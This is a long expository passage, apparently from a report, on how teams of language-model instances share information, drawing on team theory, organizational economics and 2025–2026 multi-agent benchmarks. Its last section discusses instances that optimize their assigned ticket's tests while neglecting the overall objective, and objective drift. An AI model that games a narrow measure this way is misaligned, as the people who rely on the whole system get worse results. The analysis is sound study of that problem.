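Witsenhausen's problem suggests that an approximate solution can be good enough. According to Ho, a discrete version of the problem is NP-complete, yet Witsenhausen's two-level rule has less than half the cost of the best pair of linear rules. Later searches limited to simple rules found one that takes a thirtieth as many bits to write down as the best rule then known, with a cost at most 5 percent higher. Lu and Li also cite work by Grover, Park and Sahai that comes within a constant factor of the optimal cost for all values of the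 parameters k and σ. But researchers studied this problem for decades, and a new project won't have a comparable analysis.

### A coordinator that need not exist

In papers from 2011 and 2013, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis found a way to stop the regress of beliefs about beliefs. Mahajan's account extends the split between shared and private knowledge that shortened the search in the single-round case. At each step, the shared part is what all instances know and will go on knowing, and the private part is the rest of what each instance knows.

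The next step is to imagine a coordinator who sees only the common part. Because the right action may depend on local facts the coordinator can't see, it gives each instance a prescription, which lists an action for every value the instance's local information could take. The instance looks up its own value and takes the listed action. The coordinator keeps a running estimate of the state and of every instance's local information, based on the common facts and the prescriptions it has already issued. Since it is a single decision maker with perfect memory, it can plan backwards from the last step in the usual way.

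The instances don't need a real coordinator, because each knows the common information and can calculate the same prescriptions from it. Actions can also serve as signals: if every instance can see an action and knows the prescription behind it, they can all infer something about the local facts that led to it, and the plan can account for this in advance.

One use of the common-information method is for teams whose members learn what the others saw and did after a delay of k steps. Witsenhausen proposed in 1971 that, in place of their shared history, members needed only the probabilities for the state k steps ago. Others proved this true for a delay of one step but false for longer delays. Mahajan reports no positive result for longer delays until the common-information method, which also tracks what each member may have seen in the last k steps.

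The method takes more computation when more information stays local. If an instance's local information is its last k yes-or-no observations, a prescription has to cover 2ᵏ cases. With two actions, there are 4 possible prescriptions for k = 1, 256 for k = 3 and more than 4 billion for k = 5. In Witsenhausen's problem, the controllers have no observation in common, so a prescription is a controller's whole decision rule and the method saves no computation.

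For instances that share a repository, the common part is roughly what they have all pushed and read, and the local part is whatever each has found out since. If a developer has the instances push and read more often, they have to guess less about one another, but each spends more of its context on the others' work.

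## What a message is worth and what is lost in passing it on

An instance should send a message only if the resulting improvement in decisions outweighs the resources used to write and read it. In the two-module example, where each instance sees only its own target, t₁ or t₂, the lowest expected loss without communication is 1.

Suppose instance 1 tells instance 2 the value of t₁ and gets no reply. Instance 2 can now work out which setting instance 1 will choose, so it is as well off as when it could read that setting in a file, and the expected loss falls to 5/6. If instance 2 also reports t₂, both know everything and the expected loss falls to 2/3. Each message therefore reduces the expected loss by 1/6, and an instance should send one only if doing so adds less than that to the loss. If sending adds the same amount for both messages, the instances should send both or neither.

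Team theory can compare the benefits of a huge variety of information structures, but the analyst has to get their costs from elsewhere. *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* (Garicano and Prat, 2011) calls this the theory's main weakness.

Instance 1 gets the full value of its message only if it also moves further towards its own target, as it did when instance 2 could read its setting. If it sent the message but kept to the halfway rule, the loss would fall only to 7/8, which wastes a quarter of the message's value. Garicano and Prat describe a model by Dessein and Santos with the same effect. In that model, messages get through only with some probability, and the higher that probability is, the more closely each worker can follow local circumstances.

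The value of a message also depends on how tightly the modules are coupled. With a weight of k on the mismatch, a message is worth k²/((1 + k)(1 + 2k)), which is 0.008 at a weight of 0.1, 0.43 at a weight of 10 and never more than 1/2. A poor rule can also raise the value. At a weight of 1, if instance 1 always matches its own target exactly, telling instance 2 about that target saves 1/2 instead of 1/6. A developer who sees a large gain from adding a channel may therefore have made up for a bad rule that would have been easier to fix.

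### Short messages and silence

Suppose the targets are Gaussian and instance 1 can send only a rough description of t₁.

| What instance 2 learns about t₁ | Expected loss | Value of the message |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Whether it is above or below the default (one bit) | 0.894 | 0.106 |
| Which of four ranges it is in (two bits) | 0.853 | 0.147 |
| Its exact value | 0.833 | 0.167 |

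One bit has 64 percent of the value of the exact number, and two bits have 88 percent.

Instances can also save on messages by staying silent when there is little to report. Marschak and Radner modelled this as management by exception: members act independently until one of them observes something abnormal, and then all of them confer at a fixed cost. In the example, reporting t₁ saves t₁²/6. If a message costs 1/6, instance 1 should send it only when the target is more than 1 away from the default, which happens about 32 percent of the time. This rule keeps 80 percent of the benefit of reporting every target while sending about 32 percent as many messages. Reporting every target would bring no net benefit. But instance 2 must be able to take silence to mean that the target is within 1 of the default. If silence might also mean that instance 1 has crashed or hasn't looked yet, some of the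 saving disappears.

### Blackwell's ordering

Anyone who knows the exact target can work out its range, and anyone who knows the range can work out whether the target is above or below the default, but neither step works in reverse. The statistician David Blackwell turned this idea into a general theorem in the early 1950s. Signal B is a garbling of signal A if someone could produce B from A alone, by summarizing, rounding or adding random noise. Blackwell proved that this is true exactly when every decision maker, whatever the payoff, does at least as well with A as with B. One direction is easy to see, because someone who has A could garble it into B and then act as the holder of B would.

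Processing a message therefore can't add information about the state to it. An instance that rewrites a report can make it easier to use, but any fact about the world in the new version must come from the original or from the instance's own knowledge.

Giving one member of a team a more informative signal can't lower the team's best achievable payoff because that member could keep using its old rule, as Garicano and Prat point out. (In a game it can, since other players may respond to the change.) But a language model may fail to ignore text it doesn't need, so more information can make its decisions worse in practice, a loss it could avoid by keeping its old rule.

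Many signals can't be ranked in this way. For example, neither the sign of t₁ nor its distance from the default can be worked out from the other. In the two-module problem, a report of the distance is worth nothing, however precise, because instance 2 still can't tell which way to move. But an instance that had to reserve memory for the change might need the distance and have no use for the sign. Which of two such messages is better therefore depends on the decision they would inform.

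### Delegation with the same evidence

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) applies Blackwell's result to networks of language-model agents. The first version, from March 2026, covers any network in which messages flow forward, without loops, to a final action. Let E be all the evidence that enters the network from outside at any point, such as the user's request, files and tool results. However the agents divide the work, the final action depends only on E and on chance, so it is a garbling of E. Delegation can therefore match but not improve on V(E), the lowest expected loss that one decision maker who saw all of E could achieve.

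To measure what a message loses, Ao and colleagues have the final agent give a probability for each possible answer. Log loss scores these probabilities by taking minus the logarithm of the one given to the right answer. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of 1 for the right answer costs nothing, 1/2 costs one bit and 1/4 costs two. Let Y be the right answer, H everything the sender knows, and M the message. If the sender and the receiver would each give the best probabilities that their information allows, relying on the message instead of on H raises the expected log loss by

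I(Y; H | M).

This quantity, the conditional mutual information, is how much, on average, someone who has read M would still learn about the answer from H. It is zero if the message gives the reader the same probabilities for the answer as the full evidence would.

Suppose a build fails for one of four equally likely reasons, and the log shows which. If an instance reads the log but reports only that the cause is one of a particular two, the message loses one bit. If the next instance passes on only that the build failed, it loses another. For a chain that starts with M₀ = H and ends with the message M_L, the total loss is

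I(Y; M₀ | M₁) + I(Y; M₁ | M₂) + … + I(Y; M_{L−1} | M_L).

Each term is the information about the answer that one message contained and the next left out. No term can be negative, so a later agent can't recover what an earlier one dropped unless it gets the information from somewhere else. Equal losses of information can reduce accuracy by different amounts. In the build example, each handover loses one bit, but the best guess is right 100 percent of the time with the log, 50 percent after one handover and 25 percent after two.

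The length of a message doesn't enter the formula. A one-line summary that names the cause loses nothing from a ten-thousand-line log if the reader only has to decide what the cause is. Ao and colleagues therefore recommend judging a network by how far its messages shift the final probabilities, not by its number of agents or rounds. But the formula also assumes that readers make the best use of what they receive, so it doesn't count the additional, avoidable loss when an agent misreads a perfect message.

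### The relay experiment

Ao and colleagues tested relays on 200 four-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of general academic knowledge, using the small model gpt-4.1-mini. In the three-agent relay, the first agent read the question and its options and wrote two or three paragraphs of analysis, but was told not to answer. The second saw only this analysis and reasoned through the choices. The third saw only what the second wrote and picked a letter. Random guessing would score 25 percent.

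| Arrangement | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 200 | 90.7% |
| Two-agent relay, prose | 200 | 41.2% |
| Three-agent relay, prose | 200 | 43.5% |
| Five-agent relay, prose | 200 | 22.5% |
| Three-agent relay, prose | 50 | 58.1% |
| Three-agent relay, probabilities | 50 | 75.2% |

Accuracy tended to fall most on the questions where the relay shifted the model's probabilities most. The correlation was 0.72 for three agents and 0.44 for five.

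The format of the relay probably explains most of the drop. Accuracy was about the same with two agents as with three, which suggests that the loss came at the first handover. An analysis of what a question is about may leave out the options, and without them a later agent can't tell which letter goes with which answer. The instructions also ruled out sending the answer, which would have been the most useful message. Much of the loss was still avoidable, because the first agent could have copied out the question and its options. The second agent, running the same model, would then have been in the same position as the lone agent.

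Ao and colleagues hid the question from the later agents so that any change in accuracy would come from the messages. The design suits that purpose, but the size of the drop is weak evidence of how much a working collective loses per handover, because its members can usually read the task.

Passing on probabilities scored 17 points higher than passing on prose on the same 50 questions. In theory, probabilities are the ideal message, since a reader who has the right ones for the four letters needs nothing else. But the two relays differed in more than format. An agent that gives probabilities has in effect answered the question, which the first agent in the prose relay was told not to do. The agent giving probabilities also had to output only the four numbers, without reasoning first, which may have lowered its score.

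Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found much smaller losses. They used questions that require combining several facts and allowed every arrangement the same number of reasoning tokens before the answer. In their sequential design, a planner splits the question into steps, a series of workers handles the steps and passes messages along, and another agent combines the results. With 1,000 tokens, a single agent averaged 41.8 percent and the sequential design 37.9 percent. With 10,000, the single agent averaged 42.6 percent, the sequential design 38.7 percent, and a debate between agents 42.0 percent. The single agent was clearly behind on average only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

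Some of the loss showed up in the transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 124 questions right alone but wrong as a sequence. In 23 of these, the right answer appeared in the sequence's reasoning but not in its final answer.

Tran and Kiela also reversed the result by corrupting the text the agents read. When they replaced 30 percent of its tokens with random ones, a lone Qwen3-30B stayed ahead, but at 70 percent the sequence was clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences narrowed the lone agent's lead but didn't reverse it. The reversal is consistent with the theorem, which compares the best possible use of the same evidence. A real model may get less out of a badly corrupted text in one pass than several agents get by filtering it in steps.

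### New evidence and second looks

The theorem assumes fixed evidence, but real collectives gather more as they work. In another of Ao and colleagues' tests, a single agent answered questions about 200 fictional entities, and a tool for looking them up raised its accuracy from 24.3 to 82.7 percent. Access to Wikipedia didn't help with the MMLU questions, where the agent scored 87.2 percent with it and 90.7 percent without, presumably because the model already knew most of what it could look up. A tool or a reviewer must supply new information to lower the bound.

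Instances working in parallel can open more files and run more tests in an hour than one instance can. The theorem compares them with a decision maker who has all the results, but a single instance may not have the time or context to take them all in. In that case, a collective can outperform any single instance a developer could run, though not the theorem's decision maker. Ao and colleagues warn that such a gain may come from access to more information rather than better coordination, so a fair test of an architecture has to hold the evidence fixed. The source of the gain may not matter to a developer who just wants the compiler finished.

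The revised version, from October 2026, lets a coordinator go back to the original records after reading the reports. This changes what makes a good report. Suppose a service center can handle eleven of twelve appointments itself and needs an outside provider for one. A specialist who reads the record of possible providers for an appointment could use one bit to report either whether a particular provider is free or whether at least one is. A yes about the particular provider completes the plan at once, while a yes about the whole record tells the coordinator to open that record to find out who is free.

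Reports also have to complement each other. Suppose two providers each have one free slot, numbered from 00 to 99, and the coordinator needs to know whether the slots match. Each specialist can report one digit, and the coordinator can then ask whether a given provider has a given slot. If both specialists report the tens digit, the coordinator may need ten such checks. If one reports the tens digit and the other the units digit, only one slot could suit both, so two checks are always enough. But when a match is unlikely, reporting both tens digits can require fewer checks on average, because the digits usually differ, which immediately rules out a match. Copies of a model with the same instructions would probably choose the same digit to report, so a developer who wants one to report the tens digit and the other the units digit has to tell them to.

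### The time it takes to read

Arrow argued in 1974 that an organization is useful partly because it can take in more information than any one person. Economists later built models that count the time spent reading. In Radner's model of 1993, which Garicano and Prat review, reading one item of data or one report takes one period, and a report takes no longer to read if it covers more. With four items to combine, there are three natural arrangements:

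| Arrangement | Periods until the result | Total periods of reading | Periods between batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two readers, one of whom then reads the other's report | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Two readers and a third who reads both reports | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Radner looked for the shortest delay, which favours the arrangement with two readers. Everyone in it reads raw data, including the person at the top. Bolton and Dewatripont (1994) assumed that new batches keep arriving and looked for the highest output. That favours the arrangement with three readers, which resembles an ordinary hierarchy. With 64 items, the fastest arrangement under Radner's assumptions takes 7 periods, compared with 64 for a lone reader, but total reading time rises from 64 periods to 95.

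These models apply to operations such as adding numbers or finding the largest, for which a partial result contains everything the next reader needs. The sum of the subtotals, for example, is the exact total. A collective that counts failing tests can therefore add layers of reporting with almost no loss of accuracy. But if it has to find out whether two failures have the same cause, the clue may be a detail missing from both summaries.

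### Specialized and common codes

Reports are quicker to read if the sender and the reader share a code, Arrow's term for a specialized language that members of an organization learn. *Language and the Theory of the Firm* (Crémer, Garicano and Prat, 2007) models a code in which each person can learn only a limited number of words. It shows that an efficient code uses precise words for frequent events and vague words for rare ones, because a vague word leaves the reader with more possibilities to check.

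An example in the 2006 draft by Crémer and colleagues has three kinds of event and two words, and it adapts easily to software. Suppose a testing instance reports failures to a repairing instance. Each failure is a timeout, a crash or a wrong result, and the repairer has to check every kind covered by the word it receives. In one unit, 80 percent of failures are timeouts and the other two kinds account for 10 percent each. The best code has one word for timeouts and one for everything else, so the repairer makes 1.2 checks per failure on average. In a second unit, 80 percent are crashes and the other two kinds account for 10 percent each, so the best code has one word for crashes instead, and the average is again 1.2.

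If the two units must share a two-word code, their best option is to give one of the frequent kinds its own word. The unit that deals mostly with that kind still needs 1.2 checks, but the other needs 1.9, for an average of 1.55. If each unit keeps its own code, members of different units will misunderstand each other, because "other" means a crash or a wrong result in one unit and a timeout or a wrong result in the other.

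Crémer and colleagues cite a case in which such misunderstandings contributed to deaths. In April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed everyone on board. Each service had its own code, which may have worked well enough internally. The Air Force counted helicopters as "aircraft", but Army pilots didn't. The two services also gave opposite meanings to an acronym for the area of responsibility and interpreted the rules for electronically identifying friendly aircraft differently.

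Whether units should share a code depends on how much they gain by working together. Suppose there are two units, each with one repairer who can handle one failure per period. In each period, a unit gets no failures with probability 1/4, one with probability 1/2 and two with probability 1/4. Working separately, the two units handle an average of 1.5 failures per period. If an idle repairer can take over a failure from the other unit, they handle 1.625, about 8 percent more. But with the codes above, sharing requires about 29 percent more checking per failure. Sharing makes sense only if checking takes little effort compared with the value of another repaired failure.

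A manager who knows both codes can translate between the units, so that each keeps its own precise language and they can still exchange work. Crémer and colleagues find that this can be the best arrangement when checking is moderately expensive. When checking is very cheap, a common code is better, and when it is very expensive, it is best to keep the units separate.

Language models know so many words that vocabulary hardly limits them, but they still have to learn the names and abbreviations of a particular project. Arrow regarded learning a code as an irreversible investment, which a person makes once. In a collective, an instance that starts each session with an empty context has to repeat that investment by reading the definitions every time.

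Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, argue for common protocols between agents. They founded a company that builds such infrastructure. If every pair of ten services needs its own connection, there are 45 to maintain, but with a shared protocol there are only ten, one for each service. But two services can use the same field name with different meanings, as the Army and the Air Force did with "aircraft". Klein and Wieczorek expect language models to help by translating between formats that don't match.

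In Crémer and colleagues' model, easier translation favours separate codes with a translator between them, while easier checking favours a common code. The model alone doesn't show which arrangement suits a collective, because language models may well make both translation and checking easier.

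## How language-model teams perform when the facts are divided

In the two-module example, each instance knows that the other needs its target. Real tasks are usually less clear. An instance may have to choose which of a dozen facts to share without knowing which ones the others already have or which would change the decision.

### Hidden profiles in people and models

Psychologists have studied this problem since 1985, when Stasser and Titus introduced the hidden profile, a task in which the facts everyone holds favour the wrong option and facts held by single members reveal the right one. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that groups discussed common facts far more than unique ones and were less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

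Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, introduced HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks for language models that divide the facts among team members. In one task, four members choose between three shelters. They all know that a town across a bridge has hotels ready, that a town beyond a tunnel has volunteers waiting, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to a hill. One member also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two each know half of the reason to avoid the tunnel. The hill is the right choice, but no member can work that out from their own facts alone.

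Li and colleagues gave three such tasks to groups of people and groups of GPT-4.1 instances.

| | Right before discussion | Right after discussion | Right with every fact from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed about half the gap for people and less than a third for GPT-4.1. Across all 65 tasks and 15 models, groups averaged 30.1 percent, compared with 80.7 percent for single instances that had every fact.

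The loss could come from failing to share facts or from failing to combine them. To find out, Li and colleagues took 18 of the tasks and forced each instance to put everything it knew into its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3 to 98.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The instances had the same facts as before and could already have sent these messages, so at least 89 points of GPT-4.1's loss were avoidable. There is hardly any information loss in these tasks, because a handful of short facts fits easily into a message. (Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 55 percent over all 65 tasks, so these 18 may be unusually hard for it.)

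Groups did better when they followed a fixed discussion procedure than when they were told to share their facts. On the three original tasks, GPT-4.1 groups reached only 46.7 percent when the prompt told them to share all their information. On the set of 18 tasks, a fixed procedure raised GPT-4.1 groups to 80 percent without telling any instance that the others had different facts. For two rounds, each instance gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summed up the evidence and voted.

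Telling one instance in four to dissent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the three tasks from 23.3 to 49.2 percent, but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9 to 30.6 percent. Larger groups also seemed to gain less from discussion, which added 35 points in groups of three and less than one point in groups of seven. But the groups of seven did only five tasks, which were different from the ones the groups of three did.

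Hidden profiles are useful for detecting when a group fails to share information, but not for estimating how often that failure leads to a wrong choice. A group that discusses only the facts all its members have will still choose correctly when those facts favor the right option.

### Problems from real documents

Park and colleagues built their test environment, TeamGym, from twelve existing collections of legal, financial, medical and software problems. The shared facts in these problems do not necessarily mislead. For each problem, they look for the pivotal facts. A set of facts is sufficient if some decision is best in every version of the problem that fits those facts. A sufficient set is pivotal if removing any one fact leaves no decision that is certain to be best.

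In one problem, a team must calculate how many digital customers CVS Health has per billion dollars of revenue in each of three segments, and identify which segment has the most. The four pivotal facts are the company's 47 million digital customers and the revenue of each segment. A member who knows only one of these facts can't calculate any of the ratios.

Nobody can list every possible version of a real problem, so a language model usually checks whether a set of passages is sufficient and whether each passage is necessary. It tries to reach the known answer from the set, then tries again with one passage missing. A passage stays in the set only if the answer becomes uncertain without it. Pairs of human annotators reviewed 20 of the finished sets and agreed that all 20 were sufficient and that every fact was necessary in 18 of them. Code repair needed a looser standard because many different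 patches can fix the same fault.

Eight models then worked on 341 problems under three conditions:

- One instance receives all the pivotal facts and decides.
- Each member of a team receives one pivotal fact.
- Each member receives source material that contains its fact, and has to find it.

In both team conditions, a coordinator questions one member at a time and decides after 15 replies. Averaged over the twelve collections, the success rate was 63.4 percent for the lone instance and 40.5 percent, or 22.9 points lower, for teams that received the facts directly. Teams whose members had to find the facts themselves succeeded 20.6 percent of the time, a further drop of 19.9 points.

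Some of the 22.9-point gap has little to do with how the facts were divided, as in any all-facts comparison. On the legal problems, success fell by 25.5 points overall, but by only 20.5 points among runs that ended in a readable decision. Two Claude models produced most of the unreadable output because their replies didn't fit the required format.

The further 19.9 points also have more than one cause. A member has to recognize that a line in its documents matters to a decision that depends on documents it can't see. It also has to handle longer, mostly irrelevant text, which would be a problem even for an instance working alone.

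### Where the facts get lost

The coordinator's questions explain part of the loss. In a test by Park and colleagues on 59 finance problems with two Qwen3 models, the coordinator's success rate fell from 62.7 percent when each member held one fact to 36.4 percent when one member held all but one of the facts. The coordinator nearly always called on the members it needed, but they answered only the question it asked and did not share the other facts they held.

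In one case, the coordinator asked a member for a company's headcount and staff turnover. The member also had information that packaging accounted for up to 40 percent of customers' emissions, but didn't mention it. Another member then gave the share as about 20 percent, and the coordinator used that incorrect figure.

Park and colleagues replayed the runs with the same members speaking in the same order and changed only what the coordinator said to them.

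| Coordinator's message | Success, one fact per member | Success, one member holds all but one |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 65.5% | 37.3% |
| Original question, plus the topics of the member's facts and a request to report on each | 69.2% | 50.6% |
| "It is your turn to contribute" | 71.5% | 64.1% |
| "It is your turn to contribute", plus the topics and request | 74.3% | 70.9% |

The open invitation raises the result in the right-hand column by 27 points without giving the coordinator any new fact or channel, so at least that much of the loss was avoidable. A specific question helps only if the coordinator already has a good idea of what the member knows.

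Coordinators also rely on knowing whom to ask. In 29 problems about civil lawsuits, each member had a short public description of its subject. When the researchers swapped these descriptions among the members, Qwen3-235B's success rate fell from 24.1 percent to zero. Even with the right descriptions, the coordinator failed to give a fully correct answer to most problems, although every pivotal fact reached the transcript in all 29, so sharing the facts is not always enough. HiddenBench may make sharing look sufficient because its designers kept most tasks only if GPT-4.1 could reliably solve them when given every fact.

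Members can help combine the facts by drawing partial conclusions from them. In another test, Park and colleagues added members' correct partial conclusions to the facts that members had reported correctly. This raised success by 15 to 18 points when a Qwen3 model made the final decision, and by 6 to 8 points when GPT-5.5 did.

Members with nothing useful to contribute can greatly reduce a team's success rate. On 44 tax problems, two members held all the pivotal facts and between four and ten others held none. Everyone answered at once, and a separate instance made the decision. When the members without pivotal facts had no documents, the success rate was 69.9 percent. When they had case documents to read, they wrote about 1,400 tokens in total, compared with about 200 from the two who held the facts, and success fell to 21.2 percent. Removing their messages and rerunning only the final decision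 brought it back to 68.9 percent. The problem also occurred with GPT-5.5.

A decision maker that read the messages better might not recover all 48 points, because Park and colleagues knew which messages to remove, while the decision maker would have to work that out itself. The test also doesn't show whether the harm came from the length of the messages, irrelevant details or wrong conclusions.

Another test varied the limit on the length of each message. GPT-5.5 teams worked from source material on 24 contract problems and 29 lawsuit problems. Raising the limit from 32 to 128 tokens increased success from 55.3 to 78.6 percent, and 256 tokens brought no further gain. Nearly all of the improvement was on the lawsuit problems, where success rose from 38 to 79 percent. Success on the contract problems was already 76 percent at 32 tokens.

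Some of the drop in performance under the short limit was probably due to lost information, because no rule can fit a long list of conditions into 32 tokens. But the limit cut messages short in about 93 percent of runs, so members might have conveyed more if they had planned for it. Qwen3-32B did not consistently do better with longer messages, which suggests that message length was not limiting its performance.

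### Training on the team's decision

If much of the loss comes from poor rules, training should be able to reduce it. Park and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, by reinforcement learning. The reward was GPT-5.5's score for the team's final decision and did not specify who should speak or what they should say.

In one experiment, researchers trained a coordinator and a shared rule for the members on contract problems. Training both together raised the average score on 36 validation problems from 12.0 to 22.4 percent. In a separate test, training the members while the coordinator stayed fixed raised the score from 12.1 to 16.8 percent, and then training the coordinator while the members stayed fixed raised it to 23.3 percent. Improving one rule at a time can get stuck at a person-by-person optimum, but in the researchers' single run it worked about as well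 as training both together.

The jointly trained coordinator learned to ask every member a short question, and did so in all 36 problems, up from 81 percent before training. This habit carried over to 26 problems about merger agreements, a type of document not in the training set, but the improvement in decisions did not. The average score on those problems rose only from 5.1 to 5.6 percent.

An audit of the transcripts showed that the coordinator reached every member but still did not get the evidence it needed. Only three of the 157 pieces of evidence required for the merger decisions came through completely, both before and after training. The merger teams had more than five times as much source text as the contract teams, and members had to answer in at most 48 tokens. Some of the remaining loss may therefore come from information that did not fit in the replies, although members often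 left out important conditions even when a short reply had room for them.

The other experiment had no coordinator. Each member held one fact from a financial report, and whoever was speaking either chose the next speaker or ended the discussion and decided the team's answer. For one set of questions, about annual reports, teams trained with two or three members and were tested on 40 problems that required four. The average score on these problems over three training runs rose from 25.5 to 40.8 percent. The teams had the same facts and communication channels as before training, so the improvement is direct evidence that some of their earlier errors were avoidable.

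The evidence that the trained teams shared more is weaker. In the run Park and colleagues examined most closely, every member spoke in 82.5 percent of test problems, up from 62.5 percent, but the share of pivotal facts that appeared in the transcript stayed at about 63 percent. More discussions ended in a decision, which probably accounts for much of the gain. On validation problems from the other finance collection, however, the share of facts in the transcript rose from 38 to 54 percent.

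### Failures in working systems

In these experiments, researchers decide which agent holds each fact. Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, instead studied systems that developers had built for practical tasks such as writing software. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the study began with five open-source frameworks and 150 tasks, and expert annotators identified fourteen kinds of failure. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the shares of failures from a later version, which covered more than 200 transcripts from seven frameworks.

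| Category | Share of failures | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 41.77% | Breaking the rules of a task or role; having no clear point at which to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.94% | Withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; restarting a conversation; drifting off the task |
| Verification | 21.30% | Missing or mistaken checks of results |

"Misalignment" here mostly means poor coordination. An instance that withholds a fact or ignores a message may still be pursuing the shared objective. One that drifts off the task might have changed its objective or just lost track. The shares measure how often each kind of failure occurs, not how much it reduces performance, so they don't show that specification failures do more damage than withheld facts. They suggest, though, that a developer who only improves communication will leave many failures unfixed.

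Cemri and colleagues tried clearer roles and better orchestration, but these weren't enough by themselves. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their view that better models also "will be insufficient to address the full taxonomy", because even capable people fail in a badly structured organization.

A larger audit supports part of this with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organizations. In many of the scenarios their interests conflicted, but in the 224 legal ones they cooperated. The agent in charge could look up the others in a directory, but whether it contacted them depended mainly on whether the task identified who held the missing documents.

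One agent said it had not reviewed an expert's report because nobody had provided it. Another agent in the directory had the report, but the first agent never asked for it. A higher-capacity channel would not have helped, because the agent didn't use the one it had. Agents trusted the answers they did get, and Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which one agent checked another's factual claim against a source.

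### Do stronger models close the gap?

Among the models tested on HiddenBench, all from 2025 or earlier, those that solved problems well alone didn't reliably do so in a group. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1 percent, while versions of GPT-5 did little better than the much smaller GPT-4.1 mini.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a hidden-profile test with newer models. Groups of four discussed a choice between two options, such as two people to hire or two properties to buy, and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose the right option about 85 percent of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36 percent of the time, which is worse than chance, although single instances with every fact were right almost every time. All the groups were organized the same way, so the higher score is some evidence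 that better models can help substantially.

Seven of the eight models in TeamGym date from 2025. The exception, GPT-5.5, loses about 15 points on average when the pivotal facts are divided among the team, compared with an average of 22.9 across all eight models. It loses less than 7 points on seven of the twelve collections, but far more on medical records and code.

| Problems given to GPT-5.5 | One instance, all facts | Team, one fact each | Team, facts in documents |
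|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts (CUAD) | 96.7% | 93.3% | 90.0% |
| Company filings (FinDVer) | 86.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Tax cases (SARA) | 93.3% | 91.1% | 22.2% |
| Medical records (MLCR) | 96.6% | 65.5% | 37.9% |
| Questions about code (SWE Atlas) | 84.4% | 43.8% | 25.0% |
| Code repair (DeepSWE) | 72.2% | 19.4% | 16.7% |

The tax cases show that a model can be good at passing on facts but poor at finding them. Even a single GPT-5.5 with all the tax documents solved only 40 percent of the cases, so dividing the documents among a team accounts for perhaps a quarter of the fall from 93.3 to 22.2 percent.

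Information loss is most likely to matter in code repair, where a pivotal "fact" is a bundle of code and test output averaging about 3,600 tokens, and a member may be unable to fit what matters into its messages. The size of the gap in code repair is also uncertain because there are only 12 problems. Message length is a less convincing explanation for the questions about code, where facts average only 130 tokens. GPT-5.5 still loses 41 points on those questions, and most of that loss is probably avoidable.

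## How an assigned part of the job displaces the whole objective

A collective can do badly even when every instance has the facts it needs, because each instance uses those facts to do well on whatever measure of success it has been working to. Suppose a coordinator splits the two-module job into two tickets and asks the instance on each ticket to find the setting that best suits its own module. Each instance sets aᵢ = tᵢ and gets a perfect score on its own tests, but the expected loss is 2, all from the mismatch between the modules, which neither ticket covers.

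The problem starts when the coordinator divides the objective into tasks that instances can do separately. The coordinator gives each task a measure, such as a set of tests to pass, so that the instance knows when it has finished. But some of what matters depends on how the parts combine, or applies to all of them without being any one instance's job, and no task includes it. Each instance then improves its part by its own measure, sometimes in ways that harm what the tasks left out.

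Whether this counts as objective drift depends on what the instance was told. If it received only its ticket, its aim hasn't changed. The coordinator gave it a poor decision rule, and the resulting loss is avoidable. The instance has drifted if it was told the whole objective and later began to put its own part first.

### Subgoals and measured tasks

James March and Herbert Simon described the human version in their 1958 book *Organizations*. They called it identification with subgoals, meaning that people come to judge decisions by how those decisions affect their own unit's goal. Attention can produce this result even without selfishness. Jonaityte and Warglien explain in *Attention and Organizations* that dividing work reduces how much each person has to attend to, but also shapes what that person notices. They cite a 1958 study by Dearborn and Simon, in which industrial executives saw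 the aspects of a situation that related to their own department's tasks and goals.

Simon defined an organization as a pattern of communications and relations. According to the passage quoted in *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019), this pattern gives members much of their information and many of the assumptions, goals and attitudes behind their decisions. This fits an AI instance even better than an employee, who hears about other departments at lunch and remembers last year's project. An instance that starts with an empty context has only its training, its assigned ticket and whatever it opens.

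Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain how rewarding the measured part of a job can draw effort away from the rest. In one of their examples, critics of paying teachers by their students' test scores feared that teachers would drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills that the tests cover. A factory that pays by the piece has a similar problem if it can count output but can't easily judge quality, or if workers neglect the machines they share.

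In the main version of the model, the agent's cost depends only on the total attention it gives its tasks. A stronger reward for one task therefore draws attention away from the others. The harder it is to measure those other tasks, the weaker the case for rewarding the first. The best contract may be a fixed wage even when a good measure of some output exists.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also note that if the agent shares the principal's objective, the best outcome requires no performance pay. Similarly, an instance that shares the collective's objective wouldn't need its test score to motivate it. The score can still mislead it, because the score may be the only description of the objective it has. The instance may not know what else the work is for, unlike a teacher paid by test results, who knows that curiosity matters but has a reason to neglect it.

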